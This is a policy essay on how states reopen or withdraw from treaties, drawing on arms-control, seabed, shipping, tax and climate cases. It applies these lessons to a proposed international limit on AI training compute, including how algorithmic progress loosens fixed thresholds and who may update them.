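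A state can reopen a finished text in four main ways. It can attach a reservation or condition to its ratification, hold out for a supplementary agreement, or persuade others to postpone the vote to adopt the text. It can also stay outside the agreement and negotiate an exemption once other countries apply the rules.

| Way of reopening | Who must agree | What the demanding state can use as leverage |
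|---|---|---|
| Reservation or Senate condition | The other parties, who often agree by staying silent; nobody abroad if the condition works through domestic law | Its ratification |
| Supplementary agreement | Every state that the new terms will bind | Its ratification, money and cooperation |
| Postponed adoption vote | A majority of the states voting | Access to its market and ports |
| Exemption negotiated afterwards | The states that already apply the rules | Retaliation against those states |

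### Reservations and Senate conditions

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may make a reservation unless the treaty forbids it or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose (Article 19). In most treaties with many parties, a state that raises no objection within twelve months has accepted the reservation (Article 20). An objection keeps the treaty from applying between the two states only if the objecting state says so. This puts the state making the reservation in a strong position, because the others have to act to stop it and would usually rather have it as a member.

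The United States used a reservation to change a settled term when it joined the Genocide Convention in 1988. The Convention lets parties take one another to the International Court of Justice, but the Senate insisted that no other party could sue the United States there without its specific consent. Several European governments objected to the reservation, but when Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members in 1999 for bombing it, the court immediately dismissed the case against the United States because of it.

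The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, but the U.S. Senate attached 28 conditions to its consent in 1997. One of them prevents samples that inspectors collect in the United States from going to a foreign laboratory. In the implementing statute, Congress also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. No other party had to approve either change.

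The Senate could also reopen the terms of a training limit. Under the MIRI draft, a government must give the Technical Body copies of a model during a monitored training run if the body asks for them. A Senate condition that no copy may leave the United States would look modest, but China would claim the same exception, and inspectors would then have to examine each model at the developer's site.

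Some conditions also depend on what another country's legislature does. The US Senate approved the START II nuclear treaty in 1996. When Russia's State Duma approved it four years later, it barred the exchange of ratification documents until the Senate had also approved several agreements from 1997, including some on missile defence. The Senate never voted on those agreements, and START II never took effect even though both legislatures had approved it.

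### A supplementary agreement that worked: the Threshold Test Ban Treaty

President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Scher and colleagues cite this cap as a precedent for a numerical limit on AI training. The treaty took sixteen years to ratify, mainly because the two governments could not agree on how to measure an explosion.

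Each side was to estimate the other's tests from the seismic waves they produced. The formula is

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

where b is about 0.75 and a depends on the rock at the test site. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada, so the same bomb registers a higher magnitude there. If analysts set a too low by 0.35, they would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about three. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would then look like one of more than 400.

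The two governments had promised to exchange geological data that would help correct this error, but only when they ratified. Without the data, American officials had more reason to suspect cheating, and the suspicion became an argument against ratifying. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit several times. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

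Reagan wanted measurements at the test site itself. American scientists had developed a way to measure an explosion's power from the speed at which its shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb. In August and September 1988 each country measured a test at the other's site. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol in June 1990 that allowed on-site measurement of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons and on-site inspection of those above 35. The Senate consented that September by 98 votes to 0.

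Only the Soviet Union had to agree to the American demand, and it had already accepted foreign inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty. The United States lost little by waiting because both governments had said they would observe the cap in the meantime. The new protocol kept the 150-kiloton limit and made it easier to verify. But by then the treaty mattered much less than it had in 1974, because the Cold War was ending and many governments wanted to ban tests altogether.

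### Rewriting the seabed-mining rules

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea covers most uses of the ocean, from fishing to the passage of warships. Part XI gave an International Seabed Authority control over mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. President Reagan refused to sign the Convention because of Part XI. Mining companies would have had to sell their technology to the Authority's own mining enterprise and accept limits on production. The United States had no guaranteed seat on the Authority's council. Three-quarters of the parties could also eventually change the mining rules, even for countries that had voted against the change.

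Most industrialised countries shared some of these objections and stayed out. By late 1993 the Convention had the 60 ratifications it needed, nearly all from developing countries, and was due to take effect a year later. Without the industrialised countries, the Authority would have had few members with the money or the companies to mine the seabed.

In July 1994 the UN General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to adopt a supplementary agreement that nominally "implements" Part XI but in practice rewrote it. The agreement removed the compulsory technology sales, the production limits and the special procedure for changing the rules. It also reserved a council seat for the country with the largest economy at the time, which was the United States. Any state that later ratified the Convention would accept both texts together. Existing parties that had signed the new agreement could accept it by not objecting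 within a year.

Germany, Japan, France and Britain joined within about three years. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it or on the Convention. The Foreign Relations Committee approved them in 2004 and 2007. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, which was enough to block consent. They objected more to paying an international body a share of the income from oil and gas far offshore than to the old mining rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for mining in international waters under American law, without going through the Authority.

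The other governments had permanently changed the treaty in return for a US signature. President Clinton's administration negotiated the agreement, but he could not get the Senate's consent, and the new terms did not depend on it. If they had, Germany and Japan might have waited for the United States too. The rewriting succeeded in bringing in most of the industrialised world, though never the United States, which had the largest objections.

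### The shipping rules and the vote that did not happen

The IMO's Net-Zero Framework would add a chapter to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. It combines a fuel standard that tightens over time with a price on emissions, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025*. Ships that missed their targets would buy "remedial units", and the proceeds would go to a fund for cleaner shipping, especially in developing countries.

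The IMO normally decides by consensus, but in April 2025 its members approved the framework by 63 votes to 16, according to Green Award's *MEPC 83*. Riviera Maritime Media reported that the United States was absent. The approval only sent the text to a second vote in October, where adoption would require two-thirds of the MARPOL parties present and voting.

No government would have had to ratify the rules after that vote. Under a procedure called tacit acceptance, they would have taken effect 16 months after adoption unless enough parties objected. According to The Maritime Executive, written objections from states with more than half of registered tonnage could overturn the result, so supporters did not want a narrow win. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register over two-fifths of the world's tonnage, so a handful of small states could have undone the vote. Their fleets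 depend heavily on access to American ports.

#### The threats and the October 2025 vote

Four US cabinet secretaries rejected the framework in a joint statement on 12 August and threatened measures against countries that supported it (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025, reported in Cyprus Mail, 2025). On 10 October the administration said these measures might include visa restrictions, commercial penalties, extra port fees and sanctions on officials who sponsored "activist-driven climate policies" (Shipping Telegraph). The United States might also bar ships registered in those countries from its ports.

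A week later Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning the meeting for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). Some of the 57 had voted for the framework in April. Greece, Cyprus and Japan abstained.

The opponents needed only a simple majority to postpone a decision that would have required two-thirds. Postponement was also an easy vote for a government that supported the framework but feared American penalties. It is hard to say how many votes the threats changed, because oil producers and some shipowners had their own reasons to want a delay.

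#### What happened to the text in 2026

The pressure continued after the adjournment. *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* (Schonhardt, 2026) reports that in February American officials were drafting a cable to warn dozens of countries against the charge. In April the IMO let governments submit further amendments and scheduled two more rounds of negotiation, according to *IMO emissions deal slips towards 2027 as Cyprus shipowners are left waiting* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

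*IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the framework came out of the first round largely intact. The second round ended in November without an agreed text. Several delegations now argued that compulsory payments did not belong in that part of MARPOL, according to *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (Ship & Bunker, 2026). On 30 November the IMO reassigned the day it had reserved for the adoption vote to more negotiation.

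Governments then put off adoption until October 2027, as Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* reports. They also approved an outline that will probably be the basis of further talks. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the framework's two levels of emissions target with a single level that would later split in two, but it doesn't give the date of the split or the new targets. Shipping companies could also meet their obligations by investing in cleaner shipping and keeping the returns, instead of paying into the fund. The measures would start in 2029 at the earliest, instead of 2027.

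Most countries still supported the original design, including the two levels of target and the fund, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The Pacific island states had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions, so they had already compromised once. Tuvalu is now threatening to go to the international courts. The United States still opposes compulsory payments of any kind, so the weaker text may not win its support either.

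### The global minimum tax

In October 2021 more than 130 countries, including the United States, agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. The agreement was a political commitment, and each country had to write the rules into its own law. More than 60 had done so by August 2026, according to GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

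Suppose a group earns $100 million in a country and pays 5 per cent tax there. It owes about $10 million more, before allowances for payroll and buildings. The low-tax country may collect this top-up itself. If it does not, the parent company's home country may, and if that country does not either, other countries where the group operates can. This last rule was meant to make refusal pointless, because a country that stayed out could not protect its companies from the tax.

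Congress never passed the rules. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States and told the Treasury to prepare countermeasures. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have imposed extra taxes on companies and investors from countries with "unfair" taxes. Armitage and Perez (2026), in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*, link the American threat of retaliation to foreign taxes on digital services, but the House bill also named the rule that let other countries collect the top-up.

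In June 2025 the other G7 members agreed to exempt American multinationals, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. The wider group of nearly 150 countries accepted this "side-by-side" arrangement in January 2026. Multinationals with an American parent no longer owe other countries top-up tax on profits they earn in the United States or in third countries. A low-tax country can still collect the top-up tax on profits they earn within its borders.

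American law has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, about 14 per cent according to Armitage and Perez. But unlike the international rules, it allows companies to average high taxes in one country against low taxes in another. In September 2026 officials were already adapting the standard tax return to the exemption, as Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* describes.

The United States had more leverage in this case than in any of the others. Other governments were already applying the minimum tax rules, so it could name the countries it would punish and promise to relent if they gave way. Exempting the United States saved the minimum tax for everyone else but defeated the rule meant to deal with countries that refused to take part.

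### When reopening brings a state in

The Senate's doubts about the Threshold Test Ban Treaty concerned measurement. The Soviet Union could agree to the better measurement the United States wanted without changing the treaty's limit, which allowed the United States to ratify. In the shipping talks, by contrast, the United States objects to making ships pay at all. Other governments can delay or reduce the payments, but each concession weakens the framework without meeting the American objection.

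It also matters whether the people who ask for a change can deliver what they offer in return. Reagan and Bush belonged to the party that most distrusted Soviet compliance, and their approval of the new protocol was enough for most senators. Clinton's negotiators got nearly everything Reagan had asked for on seabed mining, but the senators who could block the treaty had promised nothing in return. It would be safer for the Senate to vote first, with a condition that the treaty binds the United States only after the other parties accept the change. Those parties would then know what they would get for their concession, although the vote might fail.

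A weaker text can still be worthwhile if it keeps the other members. The 1994 seabed agreement is the best example. The eleven countries that revived the Trans-Pacific Partnership also gave up provisions, and the United States still did not rejoin.

An exemption like the one in the minimum tax would make little sense for AI, though. Governments can still collect useful revenue from French and Japanese companies if American ones pay less, whereas a training limit that exempted American developers would leave out most of the world's frontier training. The closest workable equivalent would be to let the United States enforce the same limit through its own law and inspectors, but China would then have to trust American inspectors to report on American companies.

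China would probably find a demand for better measurement easier to accept, but the negotiators could not spend the sixteen years on it that the United States and the Soviet Union did.

### How delay loosens a training limit

A bomb of 150 kilotons was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974, but a fixed limit on training loosens every year as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, then after t years a training run at a limit L can achieve what originally took

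L × r^t

The shipping vote has already slipped by two years. If a limit of 10^24 training operations took effect two years late, it would allow models that once took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, assuming the threefold yearly improvement in training efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite. At the time of the MIRI draft, 9 × 10^24 was more than the training computation of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), two of the strongest models that anyone could download.

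#### How certain is the threefold figure?

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 language models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the computation needed falls by slightly less than a factor of three each year.

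*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested individual improvements from the same period and could account for a total gain of about 6,900-fold, or 2.2-fold a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. This switch helps large models much more than small ones.

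The table applies these estimates to a limit of 10^24 operations.

| Rate of improvement | A run at the limit after two years matches | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Computation halves every 14 months | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2.2 times a year | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 times a year | 9 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^25 |
| Computation halves every 5 months | 2.8 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^26 |

After two years the highest figure is more than eight times the lowest, and after four years about seventy times. A committee that chose a limit when the agreement was signed could not predict with much confidence what it would permit by the time legislatures voted.

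*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of many tests on one scale and estimated faster improvement than earlier studies had, though its estimates were broadly consistent with theirs. All these studies measure progress made mostly by human researchers. Scher and colleagues expect that AI systems able to do the research themselves might speed up progress sharply.

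However, the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured mainly helped the largest training runs. If future improvements do too, a limit that kept runs small would loosen more slowly than the table suggests.

The MIRI draft's research restrictions are meant to slow this process, but they would apply only once the agreement was in force. Until then, nothing would restrain the research that loosens the limit.

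#### The definition of a cluster ages the other way

Scher and colleagues set the inspection threshold for clusters at 16 H100 chips partly because few individuals own that much hardware, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the price of computing capacity halved every two years, the same capacity would cost $125,000 after four years. Small companies and university groups, which the negotiators had meant to leave alone, would then come under inspection. There would be pressure to raise the permitted cluster size just when the training limit needed to come down, and a government that wanted to reopen the text could ask to negotiate both changes together.

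### Who may update the limit

The simplest remedy is to put a schedule in the treaty. The Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases sets reductions years in advance, so the senators who approved it could see every planned reduction. A training limit could likewise start at 10^24 FLOP on the day of signature and fall by a factor of three each year, whether or not the treaty had taken effect.

After four years the limit would be about 1.2 × 10^22, just above the level at which monitoring starts in the MIRI draft. If efficiency had improved at the slowest rate in the table, developers could achieve only about an eighth of what the negotiators meant to allow, while at the fastest rate they could achieve almost ten times the intended amount. So although a schedule avoids a yearly argument, somebody must still be able to correct it.

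#### Updates without a new ratification

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer lets its parties tighten limits on gases it already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change binds every party about six months later, without new ratification. The US Senate approved the Protocol in 1988 by 83 votes to 0.

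Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing a procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which makes technical changes easier to adopt than amendments. A technical change recommended by the Convention's executive council takes effect if no party objects within 90 days. Otherwise, all the parties decide together.

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention used the technical procedure after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. In November 2019 they added the Novichoks, the family of poisons used in the attack, to the list of controlled chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020. The whole process took 27 months, which is quick for a treaty, but a training limit that loosened threefold a year would loosen almost twelvefold in that time.

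#### The rule in the MIRI draft

The Director-General's emergency power in the MIRI draft is much faster, but a change lasts only thirty days without the Executive Council's approval, and a developer could wait that out. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could then issue the same order again. It is also unclear whether ordinary changes need the Council's active approval. Article III describes the Technical Body as proposing changes, while Article XIV, on revisions, lets it change definitions and methods subject to the Council's veto. If the Council's silence counts as approval, a lower limit takes effect unless the United States or China objects, but if silence counts as refusal, both must actively agree. Negotiators should settle this before signature, because in a dispute each government would choose the reading that suited it.

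Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects the agreement against short-term pressure to relax the limits. This is right for a limit whose effect stays the same, but a training limit gets looser if nobody changes it. A government that wants more capable models can therefore veto each reduction without having to propose anything itself.

One solution would be to reverse the default, so that the limit falls whenever the Technical Body recommends a reduction, unless the United States and China both vote to stop it. The treaty could confine these reductions to a range, say between 10^23 and 10^24, and require a new ratification for anything lower. At threefold a year, that range would last about two years, or almost four under the slowest estimate and less than a year and a half under the fastest.

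#### Will legislatures ratify a limit that others can change?

Reagan objected to the seabed rules partly because other countries could change them without the Senate's consent. The same objection came up at the IMO in October 2025. According to Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships, the dispute over replacing tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance made the division among the delegates clear. Explicit acceptance would have given every national government and, in many countries, the legislature another chance to refuse.

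A federal appeals court in the United States raised similar doubts in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). An environmental group argued that a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties limited how much of a pesticide American farmers could use. The court held that the decision was not law that American judges could enforce. Otherwise, it reasoned, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, which might be unconstitutional. American courts probably couldn't enforce a reduced training limit either, unless a statute required a domestic agency to adopt it.

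The Senate has sometimes accepted limits that others can change, as it did when it approved the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In both cases, though, the main American producers supported the treaty, and the updates concerned particular chemicals. A lower training limit could stop the most valuable work of several of the largest American companies.

Under the current MIRI draft, no lasting reduction could happen without the consent of the American representative on the Council, so senators would be giving up power more to their own president than to China. A rule that made reductions automatic would remove that American veto, and senators would be right to take that into account.

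Congress could keep a role in the decision by giving itself a short period to object to each reduction, as it does for civilian nuclear agreements. But the 90-day review it uses for those agreements would be too long for a limit under an emergency order, which would lapse after 30 days.

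## Leaving under a withdrawal clause

A government that cannot get an agreement's terms changed can usually leave lawfully, without anyone's consent. Two treaties that limited American and Russian weapons ended this way. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement each lost a member, but the other members stayed. An agreement to limit AI training could have many members and still depend on the United States and China as much as the weapons treaties depended on their two main parties.

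### The general law of exit

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave under the treaty's own exit terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent (Article 54). If the treaty has no exit terms, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the state shows that the parties meant to allow it or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, in which case the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

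North Korea came up against this presumption in August 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could leave only if every other party agreed, and North Korea later resumed reporting. Similarly, the Soviet Union and eight allies walked out of the World Health Organization, but Helfer (2005) recounts in *Exiting Treaties* that they returned within a few years and accepted the organisation's description of their absence as a pause in participation.

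Article 60 covers material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured party may then suspend or end the treaty. In a larger treaty, the other parties must agree unanimously to do so. A single party can only suspend its own performance, and only if the breach especially affects it or "radically changes the position of every party". This last condition would apply well to a training limit, since one country's secret training run would leave every compliant government behind. But the party must first notify the others and, unless the matter is especially urgent, give them three months to object (Article 65).

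A state may also claim that circumstances have fundamentally changed (Article 62). The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that a training limit might meet this test if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

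If another developer caught up, a member probably could not cite that as a fundamental change of circumstances to leave the agreement, because the members would have foreseen it. Scher and colleagues even estimate how long a joint American and Chinese pause would hold before this happened. The International Court of Justice has also applied the rule on changed circumstances strictly. Hungary agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build dams on the Danube, then later abandoned the project, partly because of what scientists had learned about the environmental damage. In 1997 the court held that the treaty was still in force and that the new environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen.

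Leaving frees a state from future obligations, but the state remains responsible for violations it committed as a member (Article 70). A treaty can also keep some duties in force after a state leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves (Huikuri 2023). Negotiators of a training limit should do the same for the duty to keep inspectors' findings confidential. Inspectors will have seen inside rival data centres, and it is not obvious that this duty would otherwise outlast a state's membership.

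Helfer (2010) points out in *Exiting Custom* that there is also a presumption against leaving only part of a treaty. A government could not drop the inspections and keep its seat on the council unless the treaty allowed it.

The Convention has no special rule for a treaty that can enter into force only if particular named states ratify it. The legal commentator Mark Villiger assumes that such a treaty would end if one of those states later left. If he is right, naming the United States and China in an AI agreement would let either of them end it for everyone by leaving, so the text should specify whether the agreement continues after a named state withdraws.

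### The supreme-interests clause

Arms-control treaties usually have a more elaborate exit clause than other treaties. The wording goes back to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. American negotiators wanted a way out if a country that had not joined, above all China, tested a bomb. The Soviet side thought sovereignty already allowed every state to leave a treaty. They settled on language that mentioned sovereignty but not China.

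The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 uses nearly the same words.

| Words of the clause | What they mean |
|---|---|
| "in exercising its national sovereignty" | Leaving is the state's right and needs nobody's permission |
| "if it decides" | The departing state judges whether the conditions are met |
| "extraordinary events" | Something unusual must have happened, so a change of mind is not enough |
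| "related to the subject matter of this Treaty" | A quarrel over trade or territory does not count |
| "have jeopardized" | The danger must already exist |
| "its supreme interests" | More than inconvenience must be at stake, though the treaty gives no definition |

The state must also give notice (six months under the ABM Treaty) and state the events that prompted its withdrawal. Most treaties outside arms control require no explanation, and a typical notice of exit is a letter of two or three paragraphs, according to Helfer.

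The second phrase, "if it decides", largely cancels the conditions that follow it. The legal scholar Abram Chayes, cited by Helfer, wrote in 1972 that the clause leaves all these questions to the departing state alone. A government that invented its reasons would still violate the general duty to act in good faith. On that basis, the International Court of Justice was willing in 2008 to review France's use of a similarly worded exception in a treaty with Djibouti on criminal investigations. But the court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general.

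In practice, the clause makes a government wait and explain itself in public. Suppose a government wanted to leave a training limit because its AI companies were losing money. That is hardly an extraordinary event, but the government could cite a rival's new data centre instead, and a judge would be unlikely to examine whether that was the real reason.

The cases below differ in whether the departing state alleged a breach and in how the others responded.

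| Exit | Notice given | Took effect | Did the other parties stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ABM Treaty | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | No, the treaty ended |
| United States, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | No, the treaty ended |
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 12 March 1993 and 10 January 2003 | Disputed | Yes |
| United States, Paris Agreement | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | Yes |
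| United States, Paris Agreement again | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | Yes |

### The ABM Treaty: leaving without alleging a breach

The ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences. This was meant to deter each side from attacking first, since it could not block the other's retaliation. By 2001 President George W. Bush wanted a defence against much smaller arsenals, such as the one North Korea was trying to build, and he could not agree with Russia on changes to the treaty.

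The American notice cited the spread of long-range missiles and the states and other groups that had acquired weapons of mass destruction since 1972 or were seeking them. It did not accuse Russia of any violation. In a public statement that Finke quotes, Bush said the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people". It is debatable whether these events had already jeopardised America's supreme interests, since North Korea could not yet reliably hit the United States, but the treaty left that judgment to Bush.

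President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the exit took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never entered into force. Three weeks earlier, Bush and Putin had signed a new treaty that would cut each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012. The United States began building an interceptor base in Alaska that June and put its first interceptor there in 2004.

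The immediate damage from the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was small, but the longer-term damage is harder to judge. In March 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and blamed the withdrawal for them. Russia might have developed some of them anyway, because Soviet engineers had worked on similar ideas while the treaty was in force.

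### The INF Treaty: leaving because of a breach

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the US government publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that violated the ban, and later identified it as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile could fly 500 kilometres and complained that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side could use them to settle the dispute.

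In December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American accusation. When the deadline passed, the United States used two legal grounds at once. It suspended its obligations because of Russia's material breach and gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the supreme-interests clause, naming the Russian missile as the extraordinary event. Russia suspended the treaty the same day.

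Article 60 would have let the United States end a two-party treaty for breach alone, but Russia could have disputed the breach. Under the supreme-interests clause, the American government only had to decide that a breach had endangered the United States. The clause also suited Trump's second motive for leaving. He and his advisers complained that China had built many missiles of the kinds the treaty banned, which was not a breach because China had never joined the treaty.

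Without the American allegation, allied governments might have criticised the exit more strongly, but the allegation didn't preserve the limit on missiles. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a land-based cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. Russia offered to keep such missiles out of regions where the United States had none, but fired an intermediate-range missile at Ukraine in November 2024 and dropped the offer in August 2025.

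### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a supreme-interests clause too, but the departing state must also notify the UN Security Council. The notice period under Article X is three months, although Finke's appendix lists it as six.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. In 1992 international inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples, and in February 1993 they demanded access to two more sites. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the inspectors' alleged bias. The United States, Russia and Britain, which hold the treaty's official documents, questioned whether these reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider. On 11 June, the day before the withdrawal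 was due to take effect, North Korea announced, after talks with the United States, that it was suspending it for as long as it thought necessary.

On 10 January 2003, North Korea ended the suspension of its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It argued that only one day of the original notice period remained, so its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Finke notes that North Korea cited hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

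The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect but has no rule on pausing one. If North Korea's pause in 1993 amounted to revoking its notice, it had to give a new one and wait until 10 April 2003. If the three depositaries were right about its reasons in 1993, the first notice may not have been valid.

The other parties never decided whether North Korea had left the treaty. At their 2003 meeting the chairman kept the country's nameplate himself, so that nobody would have to decide whether to display it. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise the exit, which slightly overstates the record. The Security Council took no measures in 2003, when they might have been more useful. It did demand in October 2006 that North Korea retract its announcement and return to the treaty, but by then the country had tested a nuclear weapon.

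Every other party stayed in the treaty after North Korea left, and Finke lists no exit since. This is encouraging, but Japan and South Korea, which had the most reason to follow North Korea, both had American military protection. If China left an agreement limiting AI training, Japan might stay if it trusted the United States to protect it, but the United States would have no stronger ally to rely on.

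### The two exits from the Paris Agreement

A party may leave the Paris Agreement for any reason. It cannot give notice until three years after the agreement took effect for it, and it must then wait another year before its withdrawal takes effect.

President Trump announced the first American exit from the Paris Agreement on 1 June 2017, arguing that the agreement cost American jobs and gave other countries an unfair advantage. His government had to wait until 4 November 2019 to give formal notice. The exit took effect a year later, the day after the election that Trump lost. President Biden moved to rejoin as soon as he took office, and the United States was back in the agreement 107 days after leaving.

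When the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement, France, Germany and Italy refused to renegotiate it. A month later the other members of the G20 called the agreement irreversible. Nicaragua and Syria, which had stayed out, both joined that year.

Trump ordered the second US exit from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025. The three-year restriction no longer applied, so the exit took only a year. According to Finke, no other party followed this time either. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements will the public follow*, expects the agreement to continue without the United States because public support for it in other countries has held up.

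In January 2026 Trump went further and ordered the United States out of the 1992 UN climate convention. The convention also requires a year's notice, so the exit could not take effect before January 2027. This exit may be harder to reverse than the other two. Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a later president would have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 approval would still be enough for that.

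A government can remain in an agreement without keeping its promises. Finke notes that only 57 of the Paris Agreement's 194 parties had submitted their new climate plans by September 2025, seven months after they were due. The American exit cannot fully explain this, since many governments had also missed earlier deadlines. Staying in the Paris Agreement also requires little of a government, because each one sets its own target, whereas a training limit would hold every member to the same cap.

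### How often states leave

States rarely leave treaties, but they do so more often than these famous cases suggest. Helfer used UN and other official records to count 1,547 exits from treaties with three or more parties between 1945 and 2004, or about one for every 21 of the 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, a state left such a treaty about once every ten days.

The exits were concentrated in a few treaties. Of the 5,416 concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 per cent, had lost any members this way. Older treaties were more likely to have lost a member, and 14 per cent of those concluded between 1945 and 1949 had done so by 2004. Many exits are routine, as when a government leaves an obsolete labour convention or replaces an old treaty with a revised one.

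Helfer's count leaves out threats to leave and withdrawal notices revoked before they took effect, though these can matter a great deal. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on air travel, won changes to the rules on airlines' liability, and then revoked the notice.

Most treaties provide for exit in some form. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, examined a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations and found that the average one has a withdrawal clause but usually no escape clause, which would let a state temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving. Many agreements also expire automatically. Over 80 per cent of the economic agreements in the sample and just over half of the environmental ones had a fixed term.

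Notice periods vary widely. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed 86 agreements. Finke calculates that a four-month period would be at the 28th percentile of that group, so roughly seven in ten required longer notice.

#### When do they leave?

Bang-Jensen, in *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, distinguishes two patterns of exit and links how likely a state is to follow each one to conditions at home, such as political trust, and to how legally demanding the treaty is. Conditions at home clearly mattered for the Paris Agreement, since the United States left, rejoined and left again as the presidency changed hands.

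Making withdrawal more burdensome does not always discourage it. Investment treaties between two countries often contain a sunset clause, which keeps protecting existing investors for years after the treaty ends. Wu (2024) studied 473 such treaties involving 112 countries over 50 years. Countries that ranked higher on performance indicators were more likely to end a treaty unilaterally when the sunset clause posed a longer-term threat to investment between the two countries. Drafters intended long sunset periods to keep countries in the treaty, but countries with good reputations apparently needed the treaty less.

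### What happens to cooperation afterwards

A state that leaves a treaty might find it harder to make new agreements. Three explanations for this predict different results. If leaving gives the state a reputation for unreliability, every other government should become more wary of it. If its former partners feel let down, only they should cooperate less with it. If exit merely reflects a relationship that was already getting worse, cooperation should decline before the exit.

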